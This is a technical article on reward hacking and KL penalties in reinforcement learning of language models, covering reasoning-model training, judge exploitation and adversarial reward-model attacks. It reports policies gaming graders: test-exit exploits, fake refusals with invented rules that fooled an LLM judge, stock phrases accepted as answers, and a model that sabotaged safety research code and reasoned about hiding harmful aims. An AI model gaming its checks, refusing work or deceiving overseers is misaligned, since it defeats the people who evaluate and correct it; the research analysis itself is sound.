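A LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that anchoring to human behavior works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. The commenter argued that developers need a more direct definition of good and bad for such tasks. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect their own remedy to limit superhuman performance, but they think it could still allow a "decently-superhuman" system.

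Another commenter argued that if a reward remains meaningful in a new situation, normal behavior probably does too, so imitation may be no more limited than reward. Someone disagreed, replying that a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Any penalty for departing from a model that imitates people discourages unfamiliar methods, whether the results would be good or disastrous.

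A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The commenter suggested checking whether a policy's text looks normal both token by token and in summary. A summary of the Mixtral conversations would have exposed the silence, but a fluent lie could pass both checks.

### An imitator that asks for help

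Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also weighs many models of the person it imitates, but combines them more cautiously. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

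Suppose two equally weighted models disagree about how a support worker would handle a complaint:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the customer | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Pass it to a manager | 30% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Delete the complaint | 0% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 30% |

A policy that always deletes the complaint would have a KL divergence of 1.9 nats from the ordinary imitator and an infinite KL divergence from the cautious one.

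If the true model of the person is among those kept, the minimum can't exceed the person's real probability for any action. Every policy's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the person. The probability that the true model is always kept is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

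Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. They tested the method on an invented travel agency, where the imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients and had about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of its recommendations, and no client left. The formal limit is far looser, allowing the sum of θ³ to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰ with equal starting weights.

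As of 2024, Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator as an anchor for a language model, because nobody knew how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation. Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns would be a start, but they might all miss the same possibility, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this method where mistakes could be catastrophic. The guarantee also requires the true model to be among those considered, which is unrealistic for human behavior, and choosing α well requires estimating that model's starting weight. Frequent requests for help would also be a problem, since an imitator that asked at 1% of tokens would finish only about 5% of 300-token replies without interruption.

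Later theory confirms that asking for help needs favorable conditions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking for help at a steady rate. If the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the rate of asking can fall toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents that also seek reward. These agents mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm but ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

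*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to a filter that blocks dangerous actions. To find a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic, the filter picks the one that maximizes probability given the data times predicted harm. With enough independent data, that hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The filter also needs the true hypothesis to be among those considered, and a good approximation of the Bayesian probabilities.

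*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a more practical related algorithm. It draws a response from one of k models, chosen at random, and computes the probability of that response under each model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. With s = 1, the algorithm uses the lowest probability, as the ask-for-help imitator does.

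This algorithm needs only samples and probabilities, which language models can supply. But it rarely returns a response when the models assign very different probabilities to similar responses, and Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless language models overlapped very little. The researchers tested the algorithm on synthetic distributions and image generation, not as an anchor for reinforcement learning.

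## Reasoning models trained without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wanted a more cautious anchor, but since 2025 many developers have trained models with no anchor. Most of these are reasoning models, which write out their working, often over thousands of tokens, before they answer. Developers train them on problems whose answers a program can check, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program compares a math answer with the known solution or runs code against tests.

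If the KL penalty were the main reason that trained models don't write gibberish, removing it should have brought the gibberish back. Its removal is therefore a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because most of these developers also replaced the learned reward model.

### What the developers changed

The OLMo series of open models shows how quickly practice shifted. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tried KL coefficients from 0.03 to 0.1 in its RLVR stage and chose 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 13-billion-parameter one. By the end of the year, *Olmo 3* (2025) had dropped the KL term. *GLM-4.5* (2025) also dropped it for its reasoning stage, as did Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) and *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *LANG* (2026), on reasoning in several languages, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on science and math problems, both from May 2026,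 also trained without it.

DeepSeek-R1, which set off much of this work, did use a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a small penalty and a reference policy that DeepSeek regularly replaced with the latest policy. Both were also used for R1-Zero, an experimental version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

| Model or method | KL coefficient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
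| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | Correct answer, format |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | The same, plus consistent language; reward models for general prompts late in training |
| DAPO | None | Correct answer, with a penalty for excessive length |
| Magistral | None | Correct answer, format, length, consistent language |
| GLM-4.5 | None in the reasoning stage | Correct answer; reward models and rules in a later general stage |
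| Olmo 3 | None | Rule-based checks, including tests for code |
| LANG | None | One point only if answer, format and language are all right |
| Aryabhata 2 | None | Correctness multiplied by format |

Several of these developers also loosened PPO's clipping of each update, so tighter clipping does not explain why their policies stayed readable. *DAPO* raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probability of rare tokens could rise faster, and *Magistral* adopted a similar limit. DeepSeek set R1's clip ratio to 10, which allows an elevenfold increase in a token's probability.

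### Moving the reference policy

Replacing the reference policy weakens the anchor, and the formula for the optimal penalized policy gives the size of the effect. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the replacement. The first round produces a policy proportional to ρ exp(r/β). The second round starts from that policy and multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, which gives ρ exp(2r/β). After k rounds the result is

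π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( k r(y)/β ),

the policy that a fixed reference would give with β/k in place of β. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400. In the limit, its coefficient of 0.001 would have acted like one of about 0.00004. Real rounds stop short of the optimum, so the actual loosening was probably smaller.

Developers reset the reference policy because a fixed one eventually halts progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on, which shrank the updates. The paper's fix was to replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restart the optimizer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning and uses a moving reference because a policy that changes too fast under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The moving reference limits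 sudden drift but not how far the policy can move in total.

Resets may also protect against exploits for reasons that have little to do with distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that exploits tend to occur at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy makes the score drop. In its summarization experiments, resets led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, and it does not rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong.

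### Reasons for removing it

The first reason is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. *DAPO* notes that a policy can diverge greatly from the initial model while learning to reason, and concludes that the KL penalty is unnecessary. As a rough calculation, if a 10,000-token answer diverges by 0.05 nats per token, its total divergence is 500 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 50 points, while the reward for a correct answer is about one point. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty would be half a point.

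*Magistral* argues almost the opposite, that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, so storing and running the reference model wasn't worth the computation. *Aryabhata 2* omitted the penalty because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in memory on its two GPUs. In 2026, *LANG* cited common practice as its reason for omitting it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) set β to zero because earlier work suggested that this improved performance.

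The other main reason for omitting the penalty is that it guards against a reward model's errors, so it is less needed when there is no reward model. *DAPO* points out that reward models are prone to exploitation and replaces them with a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning, having seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

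This argument applies only to tasks with checkable answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that dropping the penalty is riskier with reward models and LLM judges. *Scaling Up RL* adds that the case for dropping it often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. It finds that a penalty still helps keep training stable and outputs varied when training starts from a model that already reasons well.

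### Tests that changed only the penalty

The published recipes don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. *DAPO*, for example, attributes its improvement on the AIME mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%, to five other changes. Experiments that vary only the penalty give better evidence. Three teams have run them on models that reason about images, and their results conflict.

*APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty did better on a math benchmark at most points in training but consistently worse on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), removing the penalty lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model, especially on three-dimensional tasks. A KL coefficient of 0.01 gave the best overall result, while a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient did worse on several subtasks than no penalty. *Improved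 Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily caused training to collapse, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this.

That last result is hard to attribute to the penalty making bad outputs less rewarding. At β = 0.0001, one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, enough for almost any exploit. The penalty more likely stabilized the updates. It can therefore be useful in training even if it isn't what keeps a policy from exploiting its reward.

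### Mixed languages and odd reasoning

Removing the penalty changed these models' reasoning but did not turn their output into gibberish. In preliminary runs, Mistral's team often saw text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. It was coherent, but not what a user would want. R1-Zero combined English and Chinese in a single line of reasoning, and its output was often hard to read.

R1-Zero, which was trained with a KL penalty, and Mistral's model, which was trained without one, both mixed languages, so a missing penalty can't be the only cause. *DeepSeek-R1* points to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. R1-Zero's reward did not discourage mixing, because it depended only on the final answer and the layout.

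DeepSeek fixed the problem in two steps. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. To isolate the effect of this reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency deteriorated steadily without the reward but stayed stable with it. Math performance was about the same with the reward, and coding performance fell slightly.

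This reward opposes mixing far more strongly than DeepSeek's KL penalty could. Suppose the reference policy switches language in 1% of its answers, and continues easily in the new language once it has switched. A policy that always switches would add 4.6 nats of KL divergence, which at β = 0.001 is a penalty of less than 0.005 points. If half the words are then in the wrong language, the language reward falls by 0.5 points, about a hundred times as much. A much larger β might also have prevented mixing, but it would have held back the long reasoning that DeepSeek wanted.

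Mistral also addressed language switching without a KL penalty. It translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 points to the reward when a classifier identified the problem, reasoning and answer as being in the same language. The trained model then responded in the user's language with little switching, even in languages outside those six.

The tone of R1-Zero's reasoning also changed during training. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output and found five to seven times as many by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one printed solution, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Some of this drift was probably useful, even if it would look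 like a verbal tic in a chatbot, since R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training.

Some degenerate text still appeared. *DAPO* reports gibberish and repeated words in excessively long answers, and traces their spread to the way GRPO averages its loss. GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a 16,000-token answer counts one-sixteenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore punished bad passages in long answers only weakly. Giving every token equal weight led to healthier growth in answer length. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

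*GLM-4.5* reports language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes, often in less than 1% of outputs. At that rate, a batch of 500 answers has at most about five examples, too few to correct the faults efficiently, so the developers built a separate dataset to target them. Each of these repairs addresses a particular fault without requiring the policy to stay near its starting model.

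The main difference from the 2019 GPT-2 run is the reward. The sentiment classifier gave its highest scores to a meaningless string of cheerful words, while an answer checker would give that string no reward. Gibberish can survive in the intermediate steps as long as the final answer is right, but it adds no reward and lowers it if it disrupts the reasoning.

### How much of the starting model remains

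A policy trained without a penalty may still be limited by what its starting model could do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts.

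Repeated sampling reveals abilities that a model rarely uses. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training can raise that 1% to nearly 100%, which greatly improves pass@1 but hardly changes pass@256. If training also makes the policy abandon approaches that worked on other problems, pass@256 falls. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

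GLM-4.5's training relied on this kind of rare success. In experiments on a smaller model, its developers switched partway through to problems the model failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. Performance kept improving, while a run that stayed on moderately difficult problems leveled off. Raising a solution's probability from 1 in 512 to 1 takes a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats, so accuracy can improve a lot without the model moving far from the base model.

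Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the limit comes from the reward. They trained models to produce a movie quotation about life and a box of chocolates, and rewarded only the exact words. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5% of the time, failed to learn. Models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed, because they never produced it and so never received a reward.

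The team then replaced this all-or-nothing reward with a graded one based on edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation. For an AIME problem, a language model gave partial credit for any of five correct intermediate results. Clay and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach behavior the base model almost never shows if the reward is detailed and accurate enough. But they built these rewards around a single known answer, which developers usually can't do for new problems. Their stated objective also includes a KL term, so the experiments don't directly test training without one.

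Their result suggests another reason that answer checkers are safer than reward models. A reward model can give a higher score to text that is only slightly closer to an exploit, so it can lead a policy step by step to an output the policy would never have sampled at the start. An answer checker gives no partial credit, so it rewards only the exploits that the policy happens to sample in full.

Training with random rewards gives further evidence of the starting model's influence, because these rewards carry no information and any improvement must come from what the model learned earlier. Earlier work had found that random rewards could improve the math scores of Qwen models but not of others. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the prompts as well as the model. If all the prompts are math problems and the model already tends to answer them correctly, random rewards mostly reinforce correct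 answers, because the model samples those most often. With a broad range of prompts, random rewards made the policy less certain and damaged its abilities.

### Exploits of checkable rewards

Replacing the reward model with a checker removes the reward model's errors, but the checker can have its own. The model in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* had to write its observations between a pair of tags before answering. It sometimes left the tags empty, which still satisfied the format rule. The team added a reward for length, and some outputs then contained extra pairs of tags with no useful reasoning in them. When *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applied its incentive for brevity to whole responses, the model occasionally shortened large numbers by dropping some of their zeros.

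Much of the work of preventing such exploits goes into the problems and the checker. Mistral began with 699,000 math problems and kept 38,000. It removed proofs and multi-part questions, which are hard to verify, and problems that were too easy or too hard. It also removed problems where most of a trained model's answers agreed with one another but contradicted the official solution, which was then probably wrong. *DAPO* rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, which reduced errors in reading the answers.

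DeepSeek's own training shows that the type of reward matters. The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 kept most of the first stage's settings but added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that KL coefficients up to 0.1 did not stop policies from exploiting an LLM judge. *GLM-4.5* combined fixed rules, a reward model, and a model that critiques responses in its instruction-following training, and reported no clear evidence of exploitation in about 1,000 steps.

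Exploits of code tests can have wider effects than a wrong score. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about possible exploits through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One exploit ended the test program early with the exit code that signals success, so the task counted as solved.

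The model learned to cheat on the tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time when asked to help with it. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable largely prevented the misbehavior elsewhere, although the model still exploited the tests. The study is less natural because the researchers deliberately used synthetic documents to give the model the knowledge it used to cheat.

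A KL penalty as small as DeepSeek's would do little to stop this exploit. Even if the reference policy ended the test program early in only one solution in 100,000, the penalty for always doing so would be about 0.01 points, compared with a full point for passing the tests.

OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. No published account appears to link the attack to a KL setting.

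## Policies that did learn adversarial outputs

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report policies that learned to write worthless text that earned high scores. Reinforcement learning seems unlikely to discover strange text that a grader wrongly scores highly, because it can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. Even Kwa and colleagues' direct search of two reward models found no text that training would have favored. In all three studies, training differed from ordinary RLHF in length, grader, penalty or goal, and often in several of these at once.

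### A gold judge and its imitators

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026 by a team at Meta and Yale, repeats Gao and colleagues' design with LLM judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team used about 164,000 responses that it had scored from 0 to 9 to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly, while reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores.

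The team used these judges to train three small chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The main runs had no KL penalty because the team had found that adding one didn't improve results.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges overoptimized in the usual way. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

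With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising along with the training score. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the curves alone, reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

### Refusals with top marks

The team then read the policies' outputs. One came from Llama-3.1-8B after 1,100 training steps with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it, then added text made to look as if it came after the end of the response. This text praised the refusal and stated an invented rule against exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the response a score of 9. The team found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs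 it inspected.

The team had already instructed the judges to give very low marks to any response crafted to win a high score, because it had seen such responses in preliminary runs. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target the refusals specifically, but the gold judge still did not detect them.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. On the creative-writing prompts, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.4% for a 70-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had built from Llama 3.1. On the harder technical prompts, where the baseline was o3-mini, the policy won only 39.1% of the time.

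A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses did better still. After a correction for style, it won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of the technical ones. Without the correction, it won more than 97% of comparisons on both sets. The policy supplemented the user's request with requirements that its own response met and the rival's did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had written them.

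These outputs fall between the two kinds of exploit described so far. They are fluent, like flattery, but degenerate, because no user would value them. They may also have developed from a common behavior, since chat models learn to refuse some requests. If the starting model wrongly refused one harmless request in a thousand, refusing all of them would take a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. Commentary aimed at the grader was surely rarer in the starting model, but much of it is repetitive, and repetition adds little divergence. The other two policies did not match Llama's results on Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models.

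Gao and colleagues had expected more capable systems to deliberately manipulate their graders. Here, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to mislead a judge fifteen times its size, and the training required only trial and error.

### Accurate judges that failed under training

The team measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with the gold judge's on a fixed set of responses, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. This measure was a poor predictor of what happened in training.

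| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, imitating very brief gold reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 4B, imitating full gold reasoning | 85.9 | High and rising |
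| 8B, imitating full gold reasoning | 89.3 | High and rising |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet policies trained against it received far higher gold scores. The agreement test used responses from ordinary language models, so it could not measure how a judge would score the unusual text that training later produced.

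The team concludes that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential to these results. A less favorable explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge also learns its mistakes, so a policy that fools the trained judge also fools the gold judge. The refusals support this explanation, at least for the Llama policy, because they are an example of an error that a proxy and a gold model share.

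### Adding a KL penalty

In an appendix, the team tested whether a KL penalty would prevent the exploitation. It trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with no penalty and with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the runs showed similar exploitation under the gold judge. The team notes that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result.

The effect on the training score is less clear. The paper links high training-judge scores to penalty weights above 0.01, but a stronger penalty would normally limit the score, so this may be an error in the text.

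Even the largest KL weight in the sweep left the policy considerable freedom. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, a response that scores one standard deviation above its group's mean can offset roughly 10 nats of divergence at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. The division also weakens the penalty relative to the reward when a group's scores are close together. If their standard deviation is only a tenth of a point, a gain of a tenth of a point can offset the same amount of divergence.

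The sweep covers one starting policy and one judge, which is not a reasoning judge, so it can't show whether a penalty would have prevented the fake refusals. The paper's sample outputs come from policies trained with reasoning judges, so it is also unclear what the penalized policies wrote.

### Collapse into a few words

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more abrupt failure. They trained a policy to solve problems, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge each answer against a reference solution. During one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had learned to write only a stock phrase that introduces a solution, which the judge marked as correct. On five sets of questions, the same judge accepted stock phrases and stray punctuation marks 67% of the time on average, although it agreed closely with people about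 ordinary answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted such responses 0.1% of the time after training that included 20,000 truncated answers labeled as wrong.

A KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing an exploit this short. Suppose the reference policy begins one answer in ten with the stock phrase, and then stops there one time in a million. A policy that always does both has a KL divergence of 16 nats from the reference. An honest solution of 10,000 tokens could reach the 500 nats estimated earlier for long reasoning. If the judge then gives both answers full marks, the empty answer has the higher penalized reward at every positive value of β.

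### Searching for bad answers on purpose

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies whose whole purpose was to find a reward model's mistakes. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model r₁ and a second reward model r₂, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the target scores a response above its average for the starting policy's answers to that prompt, the policy earns

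r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y).

Any response below that threshold gets a lower reward than any response above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the policy increases its reward mainly by lowering the second model's score. With λ = 10, a response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −3 gets a reward of 31, while a response that both models score at 4 gets −36. The method assumes that the second model is usually right when the two disagree this strongly.

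Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark, training a policy from Llama-3.1-8B each time. For comparison, they also trained policies only to maximize the reward model's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the policy's response to an ordinary one and the evaluator preferred the ordinary one. Four people evaluated 50 responses per method without knowing which method had produced them.

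| Target reward model | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Long ordinary training, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation. Llama 405B detected far fewer of the gibberish attacks than people did, which suggests that these attacks worked on it too. Otherwise, attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, unlike the refusals that carried over from a small judge to gpt-oss-120b.

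An 8-billion-parameter policy exploited a reward model more than forty times larger, so the reward model's size gave little protection. These results are compatible with Kwa and colleagues' evidence of light tails, because they searched for extreme scores, whereas Adv-RM needs only a worthless response with an above-average score.

### Retraining on the failures

Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks to repair reward models. They paired about 1,000 adversarial responses with good ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch on these pairs and the original comparisons. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

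Policies trained with ordinary RLHF on the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. The best quality they reached rose only slightly in the simulated setting, so the repair mainly postponed or softened the decline. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as standard RLHF.

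The repair can't fix errors that both reward models share, because the search depends on their disagreement. Disagreement was also almost uncorrelated with the gold score on ordinary responses from the starting policy (−0.05), compared with −0.70 on adversarial ones. Penalizing disagreement would therefore discourage strange outputs but probably not flattery or padding.

### Comparison with ordinary RLHF

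| Training | Grader | Length | KL penalty | Reward favors | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 sentiment, 2019 | Reward model | 2 million responses of 24 tokens | Held near 10 nats | High score | Fluent, with repeated habits |
| Ordinary RLHF by Bukharin and colleagues | Reward model | Best after 50 or 80 steps | In the stated objective | High score | Better answers |
| The same, continued | Reward model | 150 or 240 steps | In the stated objective | High score | Mostly good answers with quirks |
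| Adv-RM | Two reward models | About as many GPU-hours as ordinary RLHF | Not in the stated objective | High score from one, low from the other | Worthless text |
| Llama with a reasoning judge | LLM judge | Up to 1,200 steps | None | High score | Worthless refusals |

The evidence is cleanest for the grader, because *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* changed the judge while keeping the starting policies and training method the same. Policies trained with most judges learned exploits that the gold judge penalized, but those trained with judges that had learned the gold judge's full reasoning earned its highest scores. The Llama policy did so with refusals that exploited the gold judge. Every grader in these experiments was a language model of some kind, so the results don't show how a conventional reward model trained on human choices would have performed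 over 1,200 steps.

Training length clearly mattered within the reasoning-judge runs, where the gold score rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. A run stopped at 240 steps would probably have ended before the policy learned the strategy. Steps are a crude measure of training length, though, because these runs used batches of 1,024 and Bukharin and colleagues used batches of 64. If both teams counted batches the same way, 1,200 steps covered about 380 times as much data as the 50 steps that worked best in ordinary RLHF. Yet the GPT-2 policy stayed fluent through 2 million short responses, so a large number of samples isn't enough to produce adversarial text.

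The search objective made a large difference in Bukharin and colleagues' simulated setting. They counted strict successes, in which the target scored a response above average and the gold model scored it far below average. On test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 100% of the time, while continued ordinary training succeeded 1.3% of the time. This comparison does not fully isolate the objective, because the ordinary runs had a KL term and Adv-RM could choose the best of four attempts per prompt. In a more direct test on training prompts, giving the two reward models equal weight reduced success from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold on the target's score reduced it to zero.

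A policy can learn adversarial outputs without a deliberate search for errors. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge was optimized only to score well, as in ordinary RLHF.

The effect of the KL penalty is still the hardest to separate from other factors. The sweep isolates it for only one non-reasoning judge, where weights up to 0.1 made little difference. The fake refusals appeared in runs that differed from the fluent GPT-2 run in grader, length and penalty together. The lack of a penalty can't be the whole cause, because Bai and colleagues' policies stayed fluent with a penalty that the researchers thought might be unnecessary. Separating the causes would take runs with the same reasoning judge, the same 1,200 steps and a range of KL penalties. People would then need to read the outputs, because the gold score would not reveal the refusals.

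## Which safeguard did the work

No published study includes all of those runs, but several include ablations, which change one safeguard and keep the rest of the training fixed. Ablations are useful because most RLHF runs combine a KL penalty with small updates, early stopping and people who read the outputs, and any of these could explain why gibberish is rare.

### Removing the penalty

While developing InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies at a range of KL coefficients and had people rate the outputs. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty helped, but the best setting was weak, since at β = 0.02 one point of reward offsets 50 nats of divergence. Faults milder than gibberish could also explain the poor ratings at β = 0.

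*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann and colleagues, compares training small Qwen 2.5 models with and without a penalty under three kinds of reward. In the chat task, a reward model scored the answers, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared them with reference answers. In the grade-school math task, the reward came either from a program that checked the answer and its format or from a small LLM judge that was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5.

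| Task and reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math accuracy, answer checker | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
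| Math accuracy, LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Whether the penalty helped depended on the grader. With an answer checker, the penalty made no difference to the larger policy and held back the smaller one. With the LLM judge, the larger policy fell to 1.9% accuracy without a penalty and reached 55.5% with one. Training against the judge without a penalty also produced degenerate text, with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags that raised the judge's score.

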